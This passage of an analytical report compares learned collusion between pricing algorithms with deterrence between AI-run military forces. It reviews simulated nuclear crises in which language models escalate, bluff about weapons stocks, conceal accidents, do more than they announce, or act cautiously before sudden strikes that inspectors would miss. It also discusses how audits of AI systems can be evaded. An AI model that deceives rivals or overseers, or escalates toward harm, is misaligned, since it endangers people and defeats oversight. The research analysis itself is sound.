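Take δ = 0.9, C = 3, D = 5 and W = 6, with a ruinous punishment of P = −20. Holding back is worth 3/0.1 = 30. Attacking is worth

5 + 9 × [6q − 20(1 − q)] = 234q − 175.

Restraint holds as long as attacking is worth no more than 30, which is true up to q ≈ 0.88. With a milder punishment of P = −2, attacking is worth 72q − 13, so restraint holds only up to q ≈ 0.60.

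Patience helps much less here than it does between the shops, where a high enough δ always makes restraint possible. Even as δ approaches 1, the limit for the ruinous punishment rises only to 23/26, or about 0.885. Above that limit, a perfectly patient state would still attack, because the benefits of victory last as long as the punishment would have.

The attacker acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. A system that estimates a 95% chance of disarming its enemy will attack even if the true chance is 50% and the likely result is a ruinous war.

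Markets can have this problem too. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, model firms that must close for good if they make a loss in any round. They apply an idea from earlier work in game theory. Milnor and Shapley (1956), in *On Games of Survival*, analysed two players with limited resources who play a zero-sum game until one is ruined, and Rubinstein and Rosenthal (1984), in *Repeated two-player games with ruin*, brought ruin into the theory of repeated games.

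Suppose two firms have unit costs of 1 and 2, and the market price is 10 minus their total output. Under ordinary competition, the lower-cost firm earns about 11.1 a round and its rival about 5.4. The lower-cost firm could instead flood the market until the price falls just below 2. It would earn only about 5.7 in that round, but its rival would make a loss and close, leaving it the monopoly profit of about 20.3 in each later round. Flooding the market pays at any δ above roughly 0.37. Patience supports restraint between the shops, but here it makes ruining the rival more attractive.

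The usual trigger strategy fails in this market because it relies on the threat of a return to ordinary competition, and the stronger firm would not keep competing that way. Beviá and colleagues show that patient firms can still maintain restraint if costs per unit rise with output, neither firm can bankrupt the other without going bankrupt itself, and each earns more than a certain minimum. The bankruptcy condition is close to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can destroy the other and survive.

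### Fear without greed

So far the attacker has wanted something from the attack. Fear alone can also start a war, just as it could lead Schelling's householder or burglar to shoot.

Suppose peace is worth 30 to each side, counting all later rounds, and an unanswered first strike is worth 20. A side that is struck while waiting gets −100, and if both strike at once, each gets −60. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival. But if the rival attacks with probability p, waiting is worth 30(1 − p) − 100p = 30 − 130p on average and striking is worth 20(1 − p) − 60p = 20 − 80p, so striking is better once p exceeds 20%.

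The arithmetic doesn't explain where a 20% suspicion would come from. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) show that a tiny disagreement about the value of peace can be enough to create it. Their game has the same structure as Chupilkin's, in which peace continues round after round until someone attacks. They distinguish a predatory motive for attacking from a preemptive one. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, which here is 20 − 30 = −10, so neither side has a predatory reason to attack. The preemptive motive is the gain from attacking a rival that is also attacking, which here is −60 − (−100) = 40.

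If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace is possible whenever it is worth at least 20. Now suppose each side makes its own estimate, with a small error that the other cannot see.

A side that puts the value of peace below 20 will attack whatever it expects its rival to do. A side whose estimate is just above 20 must allow for about an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 20 and that it will therefore attack. Striking is better at that risk, so this side attacks too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 60, where waiting and striking are equally good at a 50% risk of attack. Waiting gives half of 60 minus half of 100, and striking gives half of 20 minus half of 60, both of which equal −20.

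Peace is therefore secure only if it is worth more than 60, and in the example it is worth 30. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's general condition for equal rivals is that the advantage of peace over a first strike must be larger than the preemptive motive. In the example, the advantage is 10 and the preemptive motive is 40.

The problem remains even when the errors are vanishingly small, so two military systems with excellent but separate intelligence could still face it. A cruder measurement that both sides could see, and knew the other could see, might do more for peace than making their separate intelligence more accurate. The market price often gives sellers a shared measurement of this kind.

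In the same model, harsher punishment does not always make restraint easier. Suppose both sides buy weapons that reduce the value of a first strike from 20 to 10, of simultaneous war from −60 to −80, and of being struck while waiting from −100 to −150. With full information, peace is now easier to keep, since it need only be worth 10. With private estimates, it is harder to keep, since it must be worth more than 10 + 70 = 80, up from 60. The 70 is how much worse it is to be struck while waiting than to fight a simultaneous war, a gap that was 40 before the new weapons.

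If the weapons are so destructive that any war costs each side 200, however it starts, neither side has a motive to preempt because going first gains nothing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that nuclear weapons will typically deter, while weapons of intermediate power, such as automatic rifles, may destabilise. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps the finding that more weapons can either help or harm peace. The conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that going first matters least when arsenals are very large. It would not apply to a very accurate missile or a cyber attack that disables the enemy's command system, since going first matters a great deal with such weapons.

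Unequal strength can also reduce fear. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, who attacks first makes little difference to either, so neither has much reason to preempt. The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an unprovoked attack.

Outside intervention also has two opposing effects. A promise to stop any war after a delay weakens deterrence by reducing an attacker's later losses, but it also limits how much a side can lose by waiting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the promise helps keep the peace if the victim of a first strike would otherwise fall further and further behind. If the victim could recover and retaliate effectively, a late intervention makes peace harder to keep. The automatic pause that some writers propose for military AI would involve the same trade-off.

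A larger disaster also does not deter a player that cannot avoid it by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to build AI that can do every kind of human mental work, in which a failure by either side would ruin both. A player that waits is still exposed to its rival's failure, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to wait or deploy. The punishment of −20 in the earlier formula deters only because a state that holds back escapes it.

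### Forces that survive the first strike

Nuclear strategists' standard answer to both dangers is that a state can restore the condition for restraint by keeping retaliatory forces that an enemy cannot destroy in one strike, such as missiles on submarines.

Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying any one missile base, and that the attacker's chances against each base are independent. If the victim has one base, q is 0.9, which is above the limit of 0.88, so even the ruinous punishment fails to deter. With two bases, q falls to 0.9² = 0.81, and the ruinous punishment is enough to deter. With the milder punishment, the victim would need five bases, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. These figures assume that any one base can carry out the full punishment alone.

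Forces that can survive a first strike also reduce the incentive to attack out of fear. Suppose that, with retaliation assured, a first strike gives the attacker −50 instead of 20, and a side struck while waiting gets −65 instead of −100. If peace is still worth 30 and simultaneous war −60, striking first is better only when the chance of an attack exceeds 94%, compared with 20% before. A state in this position has less reason to strike before finding out whether a warning is real. Retaliating slowly, as a state should when evidence is noisy, is therefore much safer if its forces would survive.

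The reply works only as long as the forces stay secure. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that defensive weapons limit the possibility of retaliation. A state with good missile defences could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that survived. In the formula, such defences have the same effect as a higher q, even if the state bought them only to protect itself.

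Automation could undermine the independence that made several bases safer than one. If the same software controls all five, a single flaw might disable them together, and q returns to 0.9. Software that could find hidden submarines by combining data from many sensors would have a similar effect.

Cyber forces are even harder to secure. A state can show that it has missile submarines without revealing where they are, but it can hardly prove that it has access to an enemy's network without helping the enemy find and close the gap.

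## Simulated crises with machines in command

In Chupilkin's game, a model could only attack or wait, and one attack ended the game. Larger crisis simulations let language models threaten, bargain, attack in small steps and retaliate over many turns, so they should give mutual restraint a better chance. The models still escalated in most of these simulations, but most also rewarded whichever side escalated further. That makes them a poor test of whether systems would show restraint when both would gain from it.

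### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action to it and then chose what it would really do. It picked from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Both sides moved at once. The side that chose the more aggressive action took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

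Payne also added accidents. Any action at or above the level of a nuclear warning had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

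No model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting positions, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation for part of this is that, under the scoring, a concession gave territory to the opponent and gained none in return.

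Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than announced, so an opponent that trusted its announcements would have underestimated it most there.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider revealing them, but no model ever told its opponent that an action had been unintended. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression and mistakenly punished them, as the theory of noisy signals predicts. An admission might not have helped much, because a side that had attacked on purpose could have said the same.

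### What a count of de-escalations misses

After one side used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases (14%), according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the rate as 18%, but the difference hardly matters with so few cases. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred.

Deterrence works by preventing attacks, so de-escalation after an attack does not measure it. Suppose a state is tempted to attack on 100 occasions, and fear of retaliation stops it on 90 of them. On the other 10 it attacks, suffers retaliation and fights on. A researcher who counted only de-escalations would examine only those 10 cases, in which deterrence had already failed, and would record no successes, although the threat had prevented 90 attacks.

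The low rate could even be a good sign for deterrence, because a state that hits back after a nuclear strike instead of backing down is carrying out the punishment that is supposed to discourage such strikes. When Calvano and colleagues saw their programs answer a price cut with a cut of their own, they took it as evidence of a working threat. The 28 cases measure whether nuclear use can force an opponent to retreat, which strategists call compellence.

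Payne's figures on threats have a similar problem. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Payne counts the rest as failures, including cases in which the opponent carried on as before. But a deterrent threat is meant to stop a rival from doing something new, so a rival that carries on as before may be complying. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

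A better test would run the same crisis twice, once with a rival that can retaliate and once with a rival that cannot, and compare the number of attacks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) covers only the second case. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, but only one has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys the other and ends the game. A matching version with both countries armed would show how many launches the threat of retaliation prevents. The experiment varied only the language of the instructions, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A comparison of armed and unarmed rivals would therefore have to keep the rest of the wording the same.

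### Deadlines and a record of restraint

In nine of Payne's games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table omits games between copies of the same model.

| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
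| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. In a typical open-ended game, its most severe action was to move nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. A losing side has little reason to hold back near a deadline, because a narrow defeat and a crushing one count the same. GPT-5.2 made this argument on the last turn of a 15-turn game in which it was behind, writing that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

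The deadline may not be the only cause, because these scenarios differed in other ways too. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

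The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 came closest to mutual restraint. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. But threats probably did not sustain this restraint. Against other models in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly warned of consequences but did little, and its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. This kind of restraint is stable only when both sides show it, and the language models that kept their prices high while rivals undercut them had the same weakness.

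GPT-5.2's restraint also did not predict what it would do later. In one 20-turn game it behaved cautiously for 18 turns, and an inspector watching those turns would have judged it dependable. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes that turn, and an accident turned them into all-out war.

### A race to launch

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, using a different kind of game. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, fought 54 matches on a small map where each side saw only what was near its own forces. Companies have released stronger models since.

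A player could destroy the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. To launch a bomb, a player needed a working silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base. Each side's uranium stock was secret. Launches took effect at the end of the turn, so a player who launched alone won, but if both launched in the same turn, they destroyed each other.

Nuclear weapons decided 46 matches, and in all of them only the winner launched. Ricci attributes what looks like a complete failure of deterrence largely to the rules, which gave the loser no warning that a bomb was coming and no chance to reply afterwards. A match with a nuclear winner could hardly have gone any other way, because if the loser had launched on an earlier turn, it would have won, and if it had launched on the same turn, the match would have counted as mutual destruction. Ricci also notes that no losing model launched early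 as a precaution, but for the same reason this is weak evidence about the models' caution.

The scoring gave players no reason to be deterred from launching. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1, and both defeat and mutual destruction 0. Launching won the match unless the rival was also about to launch, in which case a player got 0 whether or not it launched. A player that could launch therefore never did worse by launching, even if the result was mutual destruction.

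The same numbers help explain why players accepted only one of 14 peace offers. A player that expects to win with probability p averages 3p points by playing on, compared with one point for a draw. Playing on is therefore better whenever p is above one third, so two evenly matched players would both prefer to keep fighting.

In the exception, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and offered peace. It actually had 24, one too few to launch. GLM 5.2 had 11, found the threat credible and accepted. Ricci calls this the only successful deterrence through communication in the 54 matches. It worked because GLM 5.2 was far behind, and DeepSeek gave up a likely win by making peace, since it could probably have launched within a turn or two.

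More capable models did not show more restraint in this game, where a stronger player is one that wins the race sooner. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, though that is too few for a reliable ranking.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed country had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop others from building them.

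The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each version five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

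That seems hard to reconcile with nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, especially since GPT-5.2 was used in both studies. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of choices. On average, the two players in each of Payne's games made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one. The remaining gap suggests that the models also chose nuclear use more readily in Payne's games than in the benchmark.

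The country a model advised affected the share of nuclear options more than the added pressure did. Averaged across models, that share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike added at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their actual policies, which the models sometimes cited.

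The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A frozen Q-learning program always gives the same reply in the same situation, so a partner can learn how it will respond to a price cut. A state that provoked one of these language models and met a mild response would learn much less about how it would respond next time. The model's random variation would add further noise, because a rival could mistake an unusually aggressive answer for a change of policy.

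Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions offered only two choices, to cooperate with an agreement or not, and two models refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. As a check, the researchers reran a sample with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A trigger strategy consists of conditional cooperation, which the original two choices excluded.

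### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

An older experiment casts doubt on the idea that scoring alone explains the escalation in the games so far. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a world of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, without a race for territory or points. One model controlled all eight nations in each run. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are long out of date.

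Every model escalated at first, even when the starting scenario contained no conflict, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. All tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have gained political stability and influence abroad by disarming. Nuclear strikes were rare among the models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

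Copies of one model played these nations and still drifted into an arms race, so their shared background did not lead them to restraint. But Rivera and colleagues had given the nations goals, some of which conflicted, and this may have mattered a great deal.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries in which the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. Both countries found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran each version only a few times. They stress that they cannot tell whether the goals or the freely written moves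 explain why their results differ from Payne's.

A rival explanation is that the models escalate because of their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and contains little about ending a war or accepting defeat. Official statements also exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing in that willingness. If this is right, the models learned to escalate from states' efforts to deter each other.

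Both explanations could be true, since a model's goal may determine whether it draws on the aggressive material in its training data. Not all simulations end in disaster. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a set of simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, though often after severe damage.

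### Human commanders with automated forces

In the near future, people will probably decide how much to delegate to machines. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a war game in which human players commanded forces with adjustable levels of autonomy. The players switched their systems to another level to signal resolve, which is close to the commitment that Schelling described.

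The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. That would support Lonergan's concern that autonomy may weaken reassurance.

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a later set of crisis simulations that randomly varied how far a rival power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the rival's level of adoption had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is compatible with the result of the earlier games, because a rival's use of AI may have little effect on what people plan to do but still change what happens once their own machines start reacting.

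### How far the crisis games bear on learned restraint

The pricing programs learned restraint over hundreds of thousands of rounds with the same partner. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, and after 16 rounds the pricing programs were still choosing almost entirely at random and showed no collusion. Nobody retrained Payne's models on the results, and the models in *Age of LLM* kept no memory from one match to the next.

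High prices also raised both sellers' profits in the pricing studies. In Payne's games, one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so no division of territory could leave both better off. Mutual restraint could still spare both sides' forces and avoid shared destruction, but it could not let both win. The condition for restraint at the start of this report assumes that both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual conflict. If a game's scoring removes that preference, escalation in that game cannot refute the claim that systems with the preference would learn restraint.

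The results still count against assuming that capable models will find restraint unaided. Military systems would face conditions closer to these games than to the pricing experiments, with few encounters, no time to retrain and orders to prevail. Language models were supposed to make up for the missing practice with what they had read. In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, that was enough for one copy to identify the danger but not to stop it from escalating. It warned that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", but on the same turn chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would encourage every other rival.

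The peaceful runs in League and Dawson's simulated crisis suggest that much depends on the goals that people set. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only whether it receives a goal and whether it chooses from a menu of options. This would help locate the source of the escalation, but it would not test whether models can learn restraint. To test that, the simulation would have to reward both sides for peace and let the models keep learning over many crises. Forcing one system to attack, as researchers forced pricing algorithms to cut prices, could then show whether the systems had learned to deter each other.

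## Measures against collusion, read in reverse

Competition authorities want to end restraint between rival pricing programs, whereas military planners may want to create it between opposing systems. Measures that break up restraint between sellers are therefore clues to what restraint between armed forces would need. Researchers have tried these measures only on sellers, so every military reading below is an inference. Reversing a measure that destroys restraint also may not create it, because the condition that the measure removes may be necessary for restraint but not sufficient.

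### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) target the threat of retaliation in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. Their method, CURB, makes two changes to how a program learns.

The first is a penalty for answering a rival's price cuts. Over the last 500 rounds, CURB compares the prices a program charged after its rival priced low with those it charged after its rival priced high, and measures the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If a program charges 1.80 in 90% of rounds after a rival's high price but in only 20% of rounds after a low one, and otherwise charges 1.50, the difference is 0.7. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the program's score falls by 0.35 of a monopoly profit in every round.

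The second change is "belief injection". Every 100 rounds, CURB gives the program five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does nothing. The program comes to expect that it can cut its price safely.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, CURB cut the average profit gain from 88% to less than 0.3% at penalty strengths of 0.2 and 0.5, but made little difference at 0.05. With three sellers, only a strength of 0.5 brought profits close to the competitive level. CURB also removed collusion between sellers that choose quantities and greatly reduced it between programs built on neural networks.

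The penalty and the invented experiences both mattered. At a strength of 0.2, the penalty alone only partly lowered profits, and the invented experiences alone hardly lowered them. At 0.5, the penalty alone stopped a program from responding when the researchers forced its rival to cut its price. But two programs that ignore each other can still settle on the monopoly price, so Sivachandran and Paleja added the invented experiences.

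They prove that, with two sellers and a strong enough penalty, learning cannot settle at an equilibrium in which threats hold prices up. The proof does not guarantee competitive prices. It also covers only threats that are worth carrying out, a standard that very few of Calvano and colleagues' trained pairs met. It requires a penalty strength at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits, which in this market is about one monopoly profit. The tests succeeded with half of that or less, so the proof doesn't explain their success.

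The military opposite would reward a system for treating an attacker differently from a peaceful rival, and train it on experiences in which attacking brings retaliation. Tran and Yu did something close to the first part when they forced price wars on a language model and it learned to wage them. But a system rewarded for retaliating may treat an accident as an attack so that it can retaliate.

A more basic problem is that each state can train only its own system. Training on invented experiences of retaliation would restrain that system, but deterrence has to restrain the enemy's. To deter, a state must persuade the enemy's designers to include its retaliation in their simulator.

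### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra tested three measures on pairs of language-model sellers with instructions not to undermine profitability.

| Measure | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
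| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with each seller's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The third seller set random prices around 1.47, the old competitive price. It lowered the competitive price for the other two to 1.38, and they charged even less. Some of this drop was ordinary competition for customers, so the result overstates how far a random third party disrupts coordination. The ranking is tentative because it rests on seven runs per measure and a single model.

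The warning resembles telling a military system that the enemy will detect and retaliate against any attack. If the pricing result carries over, the warning alone would have some effect, but less than consequences the system experiences. Designers could also deduct points for every attack in training, and would not need to give the system a reason. This would produce restraint without deterrence, because the penalty would come from the system's own side, and an enemy could exploit that restraint.

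By analogy with the third seller, an armed group acting unpredictably near two restrained rivals could unintentionally end their restraint. If so, keeping other forces away might do more to preserve that restraint than improving either rival's system.

### When rivals move and what they see

In most pricing experiments, sellers change their prices at the same moment or in strict turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning programs change prices at random times and varied the chance that both did so at once.

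Programs without memory colluded only if they often changed prices at the same time, since otherwise they could not return to the high price together. Programs that saw their rival's average price since their own last change also had to change prices at the same time as the rival in most cases. But programs that could see and react to the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that regulators could reduce collusion by making the timing of price changes more random.

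Conjeaud and colleagues also criticise a rule in Western Australia that since 2001 has made petrol stations change their prices at the same time each day. The government wanted to help drivers compare prices, but most studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion. The researchers cite evidence that Germany's price-reporting system, which doesn't require stations to change prices at the same time, increased competition.

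This evidence suggests that two armed forces that wanted to preserve restraint would gain more from seeing each other's current posture than from monthly summaries. If they had only summaries, rotating patrols on the same agreed days would help. Random patrol times make an ambush harder, but they would work against restraint. However, the simulated sellers saw prices exactly, and the theory of noisy observation implies that a constant stream of unreliable reports could make restraint harder to sustain.

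### Auditing the programs

An authority could look for collusion by reading a program's code or testing it on simulated data. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt both methods, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict from its code and simulated data may differ from the data the program receives in use. A firm could also hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

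One proposed audit uses the records a seller collects while trading: its prices, its sales, and the probability it gave to each price it might have charged. The auditor uses these to estimate the seller's calibrated regret, which is the most it could have gained on average by replacing every use of one price with another. Suppose the two shops from the start of the report both keep the high price. Each earns 3 but could have earned 5 by undercutting, so its regret is 2 and it fails. If both undercut, each earns 1 and the high price would have earned nothing, so both pass. A seller can always pass by responding well to its market, whatever its rivals do.

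The audit is weaker when the auditor does not know the seller's costs. In a simulation from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Q-learning sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. One seller had a cost of 0.1 and an estimated regret of about 0.012. If the auditor accepted that the seller's cost might be 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, and the same prices looked competitive.

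A military system that gives up an immediate gain to preserve peace would fail this audit, which is the result its inspectors would hope for. But a system that didn't detect the gain would fail too. Just as an auditor may be uncertain about a seller's costs, an inspector may be uncertain about what a state would gain by attacking. A quiet border looks like a sign of restraint if the land is valuable to the rival, and of indifference if it isn't.

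Military inspectors would also lack the necessary data. The original audit requires sellers to give every price some chance of being chosen, so that the auditor can estimate what each would have earned. No army will launch occasional attacks just to generate data. The refined audit drops this requirement but uses worst-case estimates for untried prices, and the worst case for an untried attack could be almost anything. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the simulated tests that Hartline and colleagues distrust.

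*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a method that suits such tests better. The auditor records what two frozen programs would charge after every possible pair of prices and traces the paths from each pair back to the programs' usual prices. In the paper's example of competition, every path leads straight back, whereas in its examples of collusion the paths first pass through a price war. Across 1,800 trained pairs of programs, three measures of this pattern correlated with the profit gain at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The method misses permanent punishment, because most paths then end in the price war and look competitive.

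Inspectors could likewise give two military systems a list of incidents and look for a limited punishment followed by a return to restraint. They would need responses from both systems, because the sequence of actions depends on both. Even then the pattern would not prove deterrence, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found pairs of pricing algorithms that reliably returned to high prices even though cheating could be profitable.

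### Why the test opponent matters

The result of a test can depend on the choice of opponent, because frozen programs mostly stop colluding when they are paired with new opponents. An authority that tested programs only against new opponents might therefore approve two that collude with each other. If it tested them only against their training partners, it might ban programs that would compete in the real market.

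A military designer who tests a system only against copies of itself could likewise overestimate its restraint. A better set of opponents would include systems that attack early, that probe in small steps, and that respond late or by mistake. CURB also needs testing against varied opponents, because every seller in its trials used it. The results don't show what happens when a program trained to ignore price cuts competes with one that isn't.

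A software update can also make an opponent unfamiliar overnight. This is an argument for giving notice of major changes to automated systems, even when the drones and ships look the same.

### Agreements between armed forces

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres at sea and arranged regular consultations. States would agree on how their drones and uncrewed ships should behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps keep a hotline for incidents. They could also mark autonomous systems, keep them out of some areas, and adopt a code of conduct. Rivals could check much of this by watching how a drone behaves, without seeing its code.

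Sellers could not legally make such arrangements. American courts generally punish collusion only when there is an express agreement, as Hartline and colleagues explain, so a hotline on which two petrol chains discussed their next price changes would be evidence against them. Opposing armed forces can talk to each other, so they need not rely on their programs to learn restraint independently.

In one proposal, which is very close to a trigger strategy, a state would announce that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon but never shoot first. CNAS suggests that this could be stable if every state did it. The announcement would also give the enemy's designers a specific response to put into their simulator, since the state cannot put it there itself.

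According to CNAS, the best rules are those that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, an army that refuses to accept surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Rules without this property may fail when technology changes. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

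More recent agreements have a mixed record. Those between China and India did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but both sides mostly avoided firearms, which probably saved lives. American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued to have incidents after agreements in 1998 and 2014.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, again recommends an incidents agreement, along with a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The states that most need limits may therefore be the least willing to accept them. CNAS adds that banning automatic nuclear retaliation could encourage a first strike by a state that fears losing its leaders before they can respond.

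### How openness and predictability can backfire

Sharing test methods would make a rival's systems less prone to accidents but also more effective in war. CNAS leaves open which effect matters more. Horowitz warns that incident agreements could also reveal what a state's systems can do.

A rival that knows how a system learns may be able to steer it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves this for a common family of pricing programs that favour whichever price would have earned the most over all past rounds. In one constructed market, a rival can lead such a program to charge high prices for a large share of the game. Both sellers profit in that case, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness in a military system. The enemy could stay quiet until the long calm led the system to lower its defences, and then attack.

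Announcing a rule that ships will return fire would also help a third party that wants to start a war by faking an attack. Horowitz notes that third parties might also deceive early-warning algorithms. A narrow rule, such as firing only at the source of the shots and then stopping, would limit the damage. A hotline would let the accused state deny responsibility, although a guilty state would deny it too. Keeping the rule vague would make provocation harder but leave the rival's designers unsure what to train against.

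### Who benefits from the restraint?

Sivachandran and Paleja call restraint collusive only if threats sustain it and it leaves a third party worse off than ordinary competition would. High prices meet this test because customers pay them. Restraint between two nuclear powers usually does not, because their neighbours would suffer from a war too.

Military restraint is harder to judge when two powers each occupy part of a third country and leave each other's troops alone. The people who live there might suffer even more if the powers fought over their land, so by this definition the arrangement is not collusive. But they are worse off than they would be if both powers withdrew, and systems trained to preserve the restraint would help preserve the occupation.
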